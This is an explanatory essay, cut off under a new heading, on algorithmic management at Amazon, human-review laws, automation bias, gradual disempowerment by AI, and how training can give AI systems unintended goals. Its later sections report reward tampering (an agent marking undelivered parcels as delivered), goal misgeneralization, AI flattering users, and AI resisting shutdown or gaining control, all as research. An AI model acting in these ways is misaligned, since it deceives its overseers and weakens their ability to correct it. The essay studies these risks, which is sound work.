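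Comparing people with themselves rules out the possibility that anxious people simply score worse on everything. However, a change such as a round of layoffs could still cause both problems at once, and a worker who is already burnt out may be more pessimistic about the future. The ADP survey has a bigger problem because it compares different people. It found that workers who felt safe in their jobs were six times as likely to be fully engaged, but senior staff tend to feel safer than the people below them.

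Experiments give better evidence that robots themselves can cause insecurity. In a Singapore experiment reported in *The Rise of Robots Increases Job Insecurity and Maladaptive Workplace Behaviors* (Yam, Tang and colleagues, 2023), people who read about robots in the workplace felt less secure in their jobs than people who read about something else. The paper also includes a non-experimental study of engineers in India, in which insecurity about robots went with more burnout and more rudeness to colleagues.

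McClure found that people who fear robots tend to fear unemployment, and the Singapore result shows that thinking about robots can make people worry about their jobs. Yam and colleagues found this insecurity even in industries that robots did not threaten, so a worker's fear does not reliably indicate whether robots threaten their job.

Managers can apparently reduce workers' fear of being replaced. Makridis found that workers who strongly agreed that they felt respected, or that their employer cared about their wellbeing, were six to seven percentage points less likely to worry about displacement. Respect does not make a job harder to automate, but employers who treat people well may also be slower to replace them, which would give their workers good reason to feel safer.

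## Taking orders from machines

Many people already take orders from software, so the fear of becoming a machine's servant is easier to check than the fear of takeover. Market Realist's *AI in the workplace could spark a movement* quotes Lisa Kresge, a researcher at the UC Berkeley Labor Center, as saying that lower-wage workers worry about robots replacing them and about "being turned into robots".

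Algorithmic management is the practice behind this worry. MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026) reports that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development defines it as the use of software, including AI, to take over some or all of managers' tasks, such as assigning, monitoring and evaluating work.

### A shift at an Amazon warehouse

Amazon's American warehouses, which employ more than 740,000 people, are among the best-documented examples. The Senate HELP Committee's *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024) draws on an 18-month investigation by the staff of Senator Bernie Sanders, then the committee's chair. They interviewed 135 people and obtained internal documents from Amazon. The workers had come forward themselves, so the interviews can't show how common their experiences are. The internal documents are better evidence, though Amazon handed over only 285.

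In a warehouse with robots, a "picker" stands at a workstation while wheeled robots bring tall containers of items. The picker finds the ordered item in each container and puts it in a bin. The next container often arrives straight after the last, so the picker does not choose when to start the next task. In *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots* (Wilkins, 2026), business professor Brad Greenwood says that automation used to happen mostly away from workers. Amazon's robots work close to people and can "dictate the pace of work".

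Software records every scan and calculates how many items the worker handles per hour (the "rate"), the average number of seconds between scans ("takt time"), and how long the worker has been inactive. One worker had to average 13 seconds or less between scans, and another had to average seven. The average covers the whole shift, including time spent stretching, going to the toilet or waiting for someone to fix a machine. A worker with a 13-second target who takes ten minutes to walk to the toilet and back would need to scan an item every 11 seconds for about 55 minutes to bring the average back to 13.

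Pickers told the committee that Amazon expected 350 to 450 items an hour. Amazon says it bases its expectations on what the team at each site achieves in a given week, adjusted for the season. It then compares each worker with others doing the same job in the same building, and the slowest 5% may face discipline. But there is always a slowest 5%, however fast the whole team works. If everyone speeds up to stay out of that group, the team achieves more and the expected rate can rise. In 2020, anyone working at more than half the expected rate was exempt from discipline, but the committee could not find out whether this still applied.

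Inactivity can also lead to a warning. In December 2023 the software recorded 48 minutes of idle time for one worker, who said he had needed the toilet several times. His manager excused 14 minutes for walking there and back, and gave him a written warning for the other 34. Another warning can follow, and then dismissal, although Amazon told the committee that it dismisses very few people for working slowly.

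A human manager did intervene in this case, but was mostly deciding how many of the minutes counted by the software to excuse. Junior managers also take instructions from a program called Apollo, which shows them the checks to complete each day. One of its checklists includes whether the worker takes less than a second to read the screen and identify the number of items. A junior manager told the committee that her bosses judged her partly on whether she had done these checks.

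### Pace, injuries and stress

Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries in 2023 than the warehousing industry average. That figure understates the gap, because Amazon is so large that its own injuries raise the average. According to the Senate HELP Committee, Amazon's workers were nearly twice as likely to get hurt as workers in other companies' warehouses in each of the previous seven years.

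Amazon prefers to compare its warehouses with employers of more than 1,000 people. It also says its rate of injuries needing more than first aid fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023, and its rate of injuries serious enough to make someone miss a day of work fell by 75%. These figures are consistent with the committee's, since an injury rate can fall a long way and still be above average.

It is harder to show that the pace of work causes the injuries. Amazon argues that pace can't be the cause, because deliveries became faster while injuries fell. But Amazon also says that deliveries became faster because it kept products closer to customers and cut out steps. If so, the trend is weak evidence about what happens when an individual picker has to work faster.

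Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Amazon stopped disciplining workers for working slowly and gave them more time off. The company's own researchers, in a project called Soteria, found that both changes lowered the risk of injury, and that every 15 extra hours of flexible time off reduced the likelihood of a reported injury by 15%. They asked to keep the changes, but senior leaders refused, citing productivity and on-time delivery. The pandemic changed much else about warehouse work at the same time, so the study could not cleanly isolate the effects of these two changes.

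In a later trial at one warehouse in Washington state, pickers spent at least a quarter of each shift on a different job. Injuries to muscles, joints and nerves fell by half. The average rate first dropped from 300 items an hour to 260, but by the end of the trial it was higher than at the start. Safety and speed may therefore conflict less than Amazon's leaders feared, although the trial lasted only about three months.

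The Soteria team also suggested a pause of 10 to 15 seconds before each new container arrived. Amazon asked a second team to check the analysis, and that team concluded the opposite, that faster workers had fewer injuries. It suggested that slower workers were more prone to injury, which it called "frailty". However, the second team could not follow individuals over time, so it could not rule out that people had slowed down because they were already hurt. It also had no data on how fast Amazon had expected each person to work, so its result leaves open whether high targets cause injuries.

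Amazon calls Soteria inaccurate and says it never used the work. It also cites a Washington state judge who ruled, after six weeks of testimony, that regulators had not shown the pace of work to be hazardous. The ruling survived an appeal, but it is weaker than a finding that the pace is safe. High targets probably contribute to injuries, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much.

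In another study, Project Elderwand, Amazon looked for a safe limit on pickers' repetitive movements. It estimated that a picker could make 1,940 in a ten-hour shift before the risk of a back injury increased, according to *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*, from Senator Sanders's office. If each pick counts as one movement, that is about 216 an hour over nine working hours, well below the 300 an hour that pickers averaged before the job-rotation trial. Amazon did not adopt the limit. It says the measure it tested, which forced people to take breaks, did not work.

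There is less evidence about stress. Some comes from Amazon, where an internal report from October 2020 linked discipline over speed and errors to workers' "stress and fear of being terminated". Some workers now keep their own records in case a manager questions their time. One uses a timer on a watch, and another writes in a notebook.

### Whether people really fear the owners

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang has argued that most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism and how companies will use technology against people. On this view, the warehouse workers are serving Amazon rather than a machine, because the software has no aims of its own and only carries out the company's.

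The pickers' complaints would mostly disappear if the workers owned the warehouse, because they could vote to slow the robots down or stop ranking one another. Amazon's leaders had the same power and chose not to use it. What happened at Amazon in 2020 also supports Chiang's argument. When the company paused discipline for slow work, warehouse managers wrote more people up for behaviour, attendance and safety instead, so the pressure on workers did not depend on a particular algorithm.

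Some members of the public seem to share Chiang's view. In focus groups described by the Foundation for American Innovation, young Americans worried that AI was moving power from workers to companies and employers.

Software mistakes are harder to fit into the argument. The Senate HELP Committee found that Amazon had dismissed injured workers while they were on approved medical leave, often because its time-tracking systems had failed. Presumably nobody at Amazon wanted this. Still, Chiang could fairly reply that the company chose to rely on a system that made such mistakes, and that the company could fix it.

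The argument is weakest for systems that their owners cannot predict or correct. Owning the warehouse would not protect workers who ran it with an AI agent they could not stop. Norbert Wiener's bottle factory had the same problem, as the machine's first victim was its owner. In a 2017 essay, Chiang suggested that technology executives imagine AI pursuing a goal regardless of the consequences because their own companies behave that way. That may explain why they find the idea believable, but it doesn't settle whether an AI system could behave that way.

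Ownership still affects this second danger, because an owner under pressure from competitors may deploy a system before anyone understands it. But changing the owner would not by itself make the system controllable.

### Laws that put a human in charge

Lawmakers have mostly responded to algorithmic management by requiring a human to take part in important decisions. Europe's data protection law already restricts decisions that software makes alone if they significantly affect someone. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €825 million for breaking this law, as Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software could automatically suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Persistently low ratings could lead to a permanent ban. The regulator found that Uber had not properly informed drivers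 or given them adequate human review. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, and Uber said it would appeal.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further for people who find work through apps, of whom there are about 43 million in the EU. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, describe its main rules:

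- If a platform controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise.
- Platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge their performance, and only a human can decide to suspend or dismiss them.
- Platforms must consult workers' representatives before changing these systems.

The consultation rule addresses Chiang's concern more directly than the human-decision rule, because it gives workers some say over what the software is for. In 2020 an Italian court found that the delivery company Deliveroo had used a system that reduced riders' access to shifts if they missed work, even when they were ill or on strike. The policy would have been just as harsh if a human manager had approved every decision.

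EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*, 2026). The four were Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania (Haász, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, 2026). On the eve of the deadline, eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft. The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that are late. The directive covers platform work, so even where it is in force, it would not help a picker employed directly by a warehouse.

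A California law, SB 947, forbids ordinary employers to rely solely on AI when they discipline or dismiss someone. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. He had vetoed an earlier version, known as the "No Robo Bosses Act", in October 2025, calling its rules overly broad, as Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reports. Under the new law, if an automated system was the main evaluator, a human must review the decision and find support for it, according to the California State Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*. Workers have a right to know that their employer used AI and can ask to see the data behind the decision.

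Newsom also signed a law that requires employers to disclose when an AI system causes a mass layoff, according to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026). Unions got seven of the nine AI bills they wanted. The two he vetoed would have protected health care workers, according to Johnson's *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (2026). The Senate investigators had urged Congress in 2024 to pass a similar ban on dismissal by software alone, but that bill lapsed when the session ended.

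Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote SB 947, said that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans, not the other way around". The law can require employers to include a human in the process, but whether that person controls the outcome depends on how people respond once a computer has given them an answer.

### When a human check works

Human review can correct mistakes. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once, and nearly half of those said they were later cleared of wrongdoing. But reviewers can fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The software then effectively makes decisions that are formally theirs.

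*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) shows how strong this bias can be. In the experiment, 27 radiologists classified breast scans with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group fell from 82% to about 46%. These trained specialists looked at the evidence themselves, which many reviewers of a suspended account would not do.

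A person working with an AI does not always do better than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task and worsen them when the AI was better, probably because people overruled it at the wrong times.

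Human review is most useful when the reviewer knows something the software doesn't. A warehouse manager may know that a conveyor belt broke down, and a driver can explain why a passenger left a bad rating. The reviewer also needs enough time to look into the case and permission to disagree. Someone who sees only the software's score and has hundreds of cases to get through will probably add little to the decision.

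Even a good reviewer may get worse with time. The doctors mentioned earlier, who became worse at finding tumours unaided, worked at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help with colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. Before the AI arrived, they found at least one growth that could turn cancerous in 28.4% of patients. A few months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of patients examined without AI. The study compared different patients at different times, so something other than the doctors' skill could have changed. If the doctors did lose skill, the same could happen to other people whose job is to catch a machine's mistakes.

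A parcel firm that keeps a dispatcher only to approve its software's routes could therefore come to depend on machines in the way Samuel Butler described, even though a human is still formally in charge.

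## How people could lose control with no rebellion

Thousands of firms and government offices could end up like that parcel firm, each for its own sensible reasons. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such choices could add up to a loss of human influence over society, which they call gradual disempowerment. Theirs is the most direct argument that losing jobs could lead people to lose control, because they treat a job as a source of power as well as income.

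### The argument in five steps

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Firms need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to make it and pay attention to it.
2. AI could supply most of this instead. It could do the work, generate the tax revenue, operate the weapons, and produce the films, news and conversation that people now get from one another.
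3. Competition rewards whoever switches first. A firm that keeps its staff has higher costs than its rivals, and an army that waits for human decisions is slower than its enemy.
4. When people lose influence in one area, they become less able to protect themselves in the others.
5. No single step looks like a takeover, so there is no obvious moment to resist.

People use some of their influence on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. They also have influence because others need their cooperation. In August 1991, an attempt by Soviet hardliners to seize power in Moscow collapsed after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. Plotters with autonomous weapons would not have needed those troops to storm the building.

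Because these areas are linked, a remedy in one can weaken people's position in another. People who lose their wages may ask the state for an income, which makes them more dependent on a government that is coming to rely less on them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one system to correct another can move the problem in this way.

Losing influence over culture might be the hardest loss of control to notice. *Memetic Capture* (2026) points out that people judge their culture by preferences that the culture gave them. If AI-made songs, films and companions slowly changed what people wanted, they might think they had changed their own minds. This is plausible but hard to test, since a lack of complaints would count as evidence for it. Advertising and television also shaped what people wanted, but plenty of people noticed and objected.

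The five steps explain why institutions might serve people less well, but not why the change would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it, and says that dependence does not necessarily lead to this. Chin and colleagues suggest why recovery could be difficult. Humanity has no central authority, so it would lose control as separate decisions to delegate, many of them rational, added up. No one person or body would have made the overall choice, so none could easily reverse it.

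### An invented country

In an invented example, the government of a country with ten million people raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on wages and on what people buy with them. Twenty years later, AI does most of the work. Those taxes now bring in only $20 billion, but taxes on AI-run factories and data centres bring in $100 billion.

| | Wages fund the state | AI-run capital funds the state |
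|---|---|---|
| Revenue linked to wages | $80 billion of $100 billion | $20 billion of $120 billion |
| Treasury's return on schooling one child | Gains $150,000 | Loses $75,000 |
| Wage-linked revenue lost in a week-long general strike | About $1.5 billion | About $0.4 billion |
| Soldiers and police the government needs | 60,000 | 5,000 |

Suppose schooling a child costs the treasury $150,000 and adds $300,000 to the tax that the child will eventually pay. If wage-linked revenue falls to a quarter of its old level and the extra tax falls in proportion, to $75,000, the treasury loses money on every pupil. The finance ministry then has a selfish reason to cut schools, which it previously had a selfish reason to support.

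The government also has less reason to consult people. A general strike does much less damage because the AI-run factories keep working, but a single company that pays $20 billion in tax could remove a sixth of the budget by moving abroad. A minister with time for one meeting would probably see the company rather than the teachers' union. If protests follow, the government needs the loyalty of only 5,000 people who operate machines, instead of the 60,000 people it once needed, who might have had relatives in the crowd.

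The government's revenue, however, has grown by a fifth. *AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that growth from AI could pay for better public services without higher tax rates. The invented government could afford better schools than before, but its finances no longer depend on them.

Elections might be enough to make governments treat people well. Pensioners pay little tax on wages and few could fight in an army, but many democracies treat them well because they vote. This seems to me a serious problem for the argument, though not a fatal one, because workers also have their own reasons to support pensioners, since they have parents and expect to grow old themselves.

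The formal model in *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) gives some support to both sides. In the model, an elite shares just enough wealth to prevent a revolt. The threat of revolt soon passes, so people have no reason to trust promises the elite makes under pressure. Votes and constitutional rights make those promises binding. The paper cites evidence that European countries extended the vote between 1820 and 1938 when revolution seemed more likely.

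If automated policing made revolt hopeless in the invented country, the model implies that an elite that did not face elections would share less. But voters who already had binding rights might keep their share, because those rights were meant to outlast the threat of revolt. A country would therefore be safer if it were already a working democracy when AI replaced its workers. Even then, the paper warns that redistribution needs continuing political work to last.

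### Countries that live on oil

Some governments already get most of their money from sources other than their citizens' work. In 1970 Hossein Mahdavy used Iran to describe the "rentier state", which relies on payments from abroad, mainly for oil. Such a state could grow, buy off pressure groups and suppress dissent without taxing its citizens. Smith and Waldner write in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that later scholars summed up the idea as "no representation without taxation".

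Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI with these countries. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) goes further and says that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, mainly because their governments have no incentive to look after them. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have spent heavily on their citizens.

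The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each country earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. From 1971 to 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that credible threats of revolt led rulers like Oman's to build welfare states. If they are right, AI could remove this reason to provide welfare by making revolt hopeless.

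Norway is the usual counterexample. Oil provides about 30% of its government's revenue, and the state has put much of the money into a public fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Norway was a stable democracy with little corruption long before it found oil, and it still is. Its example shows that a democracy can share a windfall. But most of the government's revenue comes from other sources, and Norwegians still do most of the country's work, so the government has always needed its people, unlike the government in the invented country.

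Norway might also have done well for reasons unrelated to its institutions. *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series about states that no longer need their people, contrasts Norway with the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One reader objected that the two countries differ in too many ways for the contrast to prove anything. The series cites the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl, who argued that economies and institutions gradually reshape each other. If so, good institutions might not stay good once the money came from elsewhere.

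Smith and Waldner doubt that oil generally harms democracy. Latin American oil producers have become democratic since the early 1980s, as have Indonesia and Mexico after long dictatorships. Smith and Waldner find that any political curse is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that the evidence disappears once they correct for survivorship bias among the small states there. The economic version of the curse is also disputed. In *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse?*, Frankel (2026) rejects the idea that producing more oil and gas must crowd out manufacturing.

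The comparison therefore supports only the claim that a government can neglect its citizens if it doesn't need their taxes. Some governments do, but institutions and the threat of revolt make a large difference.

AI could make a government depend on its citizens even less than oil does. Oil states still need human nurses, clerks and soldiers. Falling oil prices can also make a government rely more on taxpayers again, whereas *Structural Dissolution* (2026) expects one form of AI revenue to be continuous and to grow with use. But oil lies in one place, where one government can control it, while many companies and countries can build AI. Unlike an oil state, a country without an AI industry might lose its wage taxes and gain nothing in return.

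### What people might keep

In his rough notes *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson argues that losing wages would not take economic power away from humanity. If nobody earned wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. Even if AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the proceeds to people. Humans would remain the customers who decide which films, news and companions succeed.

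*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) used a model to test whether taxing AI would drive the industry away or shrink it until the tax raised nothing. Revenue kept rising with the tax rate even when the supply of AI shrank in response, though it was 5% to 25% lower than it would have been without that response. Output settled at about 78% of its untaxed level. A government could therefore fund people's incomes this way, but with a considerable loss of output.

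*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) surveys policies for a transition to an economy in which AI produces the goods and makes all the essential decisions. People in such an economy could live well on payments and still have little say in how it is run, like the well-kept humans in Samuel Butler's letter.

Property rights also depend on a state to enforce them. A worker who loses their savings can earn more, but a person who lives entirely on dividends or state payments has no other income if those stop. Legal ownership can also become a formality. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs still collects British taxes in the king's name, but the king no longer decides how to spend them. The monarchy is a poor model for a loss of power that nobody sees, however, because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution.

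Davidson accepts that most people could lose influence, since only a small share own much capital. He expects power to concentrate among owners, executives and officials. He guesses that a future in which AI does what people intend and everyone still loses power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. A redundant lorry driver might see little difference between losing influence to a few rich people and losing it to nobody in particular. But if a few people still had control, they could change course, and others could try to persuade or remove them.

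AI might help people keep control. Davidson thinks truthful AI assistants would warn leaders before they lost power, and the leaders could then agree to prevent it, since only a few countries and companies lead the field. He also doubts AI would stay slightly misaligned for long, because millions of AI systems could be working on the problem.

This defence depends on whom the AI serves. A tax office's AI might faithfully pursue the tax office's targets at the expense of both citizens and the minister nominally in charge. This could happen even if the AI were well designed, because large organisations already pursue aims that none of their members chose. Davidson also describes how truthful AI could fail to help. People might come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the danger, and companies would sell it to them.

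Davidson's last objection is that a gradual problem leaves time for a response, but extra time would help only if people noticed the problem and still had the power to fix it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of human control might go undetected until people have given up their authority. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this could look in politics, with people still voting and parliaments still setting budgets while the real decisions move elsewhere.

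### Slow adoption

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools, and disputes that AI is something like a separate species. In their account, a new method has to become a useful product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work, before it has broad effects. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. They expect many future jobs to consist of directing and checking AI.

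In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan lists safety requirements, organisations, laws and norms as limits on the speed of change, and expects the effects to unfold over decades. This challenges the claim that competition rewards whoever switches first. A hospital that replaces its doctors too early may face patient deaths and lawsuits, which would harm it more than a higher wage bill.

The lack of mass unemployment so far fits this view, but it also fits the early stages of gradual disempowerment. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens replies that gradual early effects do not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. If the argument for gradual disempowerment is right, slow adoption only delays the loss of control, unless people use the time to strengthen their position. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to supervise AI, but supervisors would protect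 human control only if they could overrule the machine in practice, and the radiologists' mistakes showed that many reviewers cannot.

A steady pace of change may also be misleading. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models two ways that AI could replace workers. In one, each firm gradually reduces its share of human staff as AI improves. In the other, some firms use only people and others only machines. Better AI may then have little visible effect until machine production becomes cheaper than human production, and then the human firms disappear together. An economist who watched only employment would see little warning of this.

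Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that everything will turn out well by itself. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* stresses that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and rejects the idea that technology determines what society becomes. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), they argue for making society more resilient through ordinary policymaking and discuss why governments have been reluctant to fund resilience. That reluctance is a problem for their position, because institutions protect people only if someone maintains them.

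Jedlička, who expects organised resistance, doubts that the loss of control would stay gradual. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of advanced AI. This break could come before the technology itself. Mass protests might then stop the loss of control, or a frightened government might rush to build AI before its rivals. Both seem possible, so resistance makes the outcome harder to predict but not necessarily safer.

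### Which fears this supports, and what to look for

Gradual disempowerment gives people a second reason to fear replacement. If they lose their work, they could also lose the bargaining power that made others listen to them, even if the state replaced their wages. Gradual disempowerment is also a reason to fear dependence, because people who can no longer run a system themselves find it harder to change or stop it.

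The argument does not require machines to be conscious, hate anyone or revolt. Researchers disagree about whether it requires misalignment. Davidson thinks the most convincing versions either require it or end with a few people in power, while Kulveit and colleagues think competition between institutions could be enough without it.

The first signs would probably appear in public accounts. If AI were weakening people's economic position, wages would shrink as a share of national income and of the tax base, and would not recover as new kinds of work appeared. They could recover, though. In the mature economy modelled in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, labour's share of income ranges from about 40% to 67%, depending on how many new tasks people get. But a falling share would show only that people were becoming less necessary. Researchers would also have to check whether governments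 then became less responsive, for instance by cutting schools that voters wanted to keep.

Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measures, such as the share of major company decisions that AI makes, the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision, and the amount of popular culture AI produces. They would also track whether laws are becoming too complex for people to follow. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) suggests watching whether important actions become harder to trace back to a human decision. None of these is a complete test, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that researchers still lack a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, at least for military AI.

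Some researchers have started by studying individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for cases in which the AI might distort a person's beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or lead them to act against their own values. In one pattern, people repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner and apparently sent the AI's messages word for word.

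The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The kind of people who left ratings may have changed, so the rise is weak evidence of a trend. Users also rated these conversations more favourably than average, so companies that train AI to please people may be rewarding the wrong behaviour. This is a reason to be cautious about relying on AI to defend its users' interests.

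Even a clear rise would not show that society was losing control, because Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for harm in single conversations, while gradual disempowerment concerns whole institutions. They suggest the two could be linked if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, even though the teams' work reflects human values less well. *I started with a workplace question*, a forum post from July 2026, asks whether dependence on AI at work could be an early sign of the same process. Its evidence is a small survey of workers' self-reported habits, so it cannot show what caused those habits.

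A better test of control would be how often people manage to reverse a decision to use AI. Researchers could count the companies and public bodies that withdrew a system after complaints, and record how long each withdrawal took and whether anyone could still do the work by hand. By that test, the Dutch regulator's fine against Uber is mildly encouraging, although it came years after the suspensions.

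## Why a machine might acquire goals that conflict with ours

People could lose control to AI systems that do just what their owners ask, but a takeover requires a system that works against people and resists correction. Nobody would have to build such a system deliberately. According to the usual argument, training can leave a system with a goal its makers never intended, and almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Small experiments and some mathematics support this argument, but critics dispute how far either applies to current AI models.

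### What "goal" means here

An AI system can have a goal without feeling or wanting anything, as long as it keeps reaching the same outcome by different means. A program that always sends lorries down the same road has no goal in this sense, because it fails when a bridge on that road closes. If a program instead finds another route, and a third when that one floods, the easiest way to predict what it will do is to work out where it is sending the lorries.

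*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines goal-directedness by comparing two explanations of a system's behaviour. One treats the system as if it were maximising some score, and the other treats it as a device that follows a fixed pattern. If the first explains the behaviour better, the system counts as goal-directed. The score it appears to maximise may differ from the one its trainers intended.

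People tend to read more than this into machines. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of someone who says a vending machine is taking a long time to think about their hot chocolate.

### Rewards that measure the wrong thing

Developers train many AI agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and receives a score called a reward. The reward has to be something a computer can measure, and it is often only a stand-in for what the developers want.

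Suppose a parcel firm rewards an agent for every parcel listed as delivered. If the agent can edit the list, it can earn the same reward by marking parcels as delivered while they are still in the lorry. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro described a similar fault in a 2008 talk (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). His example was a chess robot that keeps a count of the games it has won. If its goal is to make the count as large as possible, it can change the number without playing chess.

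Omohundro's remedy is to define the goal by what should happen in the world. But training software can only measure the world indirectly, through records, camera images and people's ratings, and any of these can be wrong. In Norbert Wiener's example of a bottle factory, the number of bottles was likewise a poor measure of what the owner wanted.

Even a perfect measure of behaviour would not guarantee that a machine learns the right goal, because a reward strengthens whatever behaviour earned it without specifying what was good about that behaviour.

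### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts on the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Langosco and colleagues rewarded their agent only for reaching the coin, so the reward measured exactly what they wanted. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

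In the training levels, going right and getting the coin had always earned the same reward, and going right was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization: an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They consider it potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, while a skilled one can do a great deal in pursuit of the wrong goal.

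The problem can be hard to see from scores alone. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin 59% of the time after the coin was moved. A baseline agent got it 55.5% of the time, because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

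Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations, which improved its results. However, methods that used the agent's internal state to decide when to ask requested help only after the agent had made a mistake. The researchers found signs that the internal state did not represent the coin at all, which would explain why moving the coin did not register as unfamiliar.

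An agent can also learn to treat a means as an end. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

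More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it wherever it was placed. But developers have to know what to vary. The CoinRun researchers knew that the coin's position was the problem because they had set it up that way. They were also working with an agent far simpler than today's models, so their experiments show that training can produce the wrong goal, but not how often it does.

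### Whether trained systems have fixed goals

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Belrose and Pope doubt that training gives a system an inner goal that drives everything it does. They think training produces habits that different situations trigger, and that people may then describe some of those habits as a goal.

A program can search hard for plans that score well without looking for inventive ways to achieve what the score is meant to measure. Belrose and Pope illustrate this with an imagined hospital planning system. A language model proposes many plans for an operation, a second program estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Belrose and Pope think a powerful version would be more likely to choose something silly that happened to score well, such as having staff clean the operating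 room forever, than to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery.

Their objection does not affect the CoinRun result, because Langosco and colleagues also define a goal by behaviour. It does weaken the inference from a wrong goal in a game to a goal that a system pursues cleverly in every situation. The researcher Joe Carlsmith, whose report on deceptive AI they were criticising, replies that explicit goals do explain much of what people do. For example, someone buys a plane ticket to New York because they want to go there and know the ticket will get them there. If an AI system planned in the same way, calling its goal a mere description would not be very reassuring.

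Companies have a commercial reason to build systems that plan around obstacles, because a customer who gives an agent a week's work wants it to try another approach when the first one fails.

### Why different goals lead to the same steps

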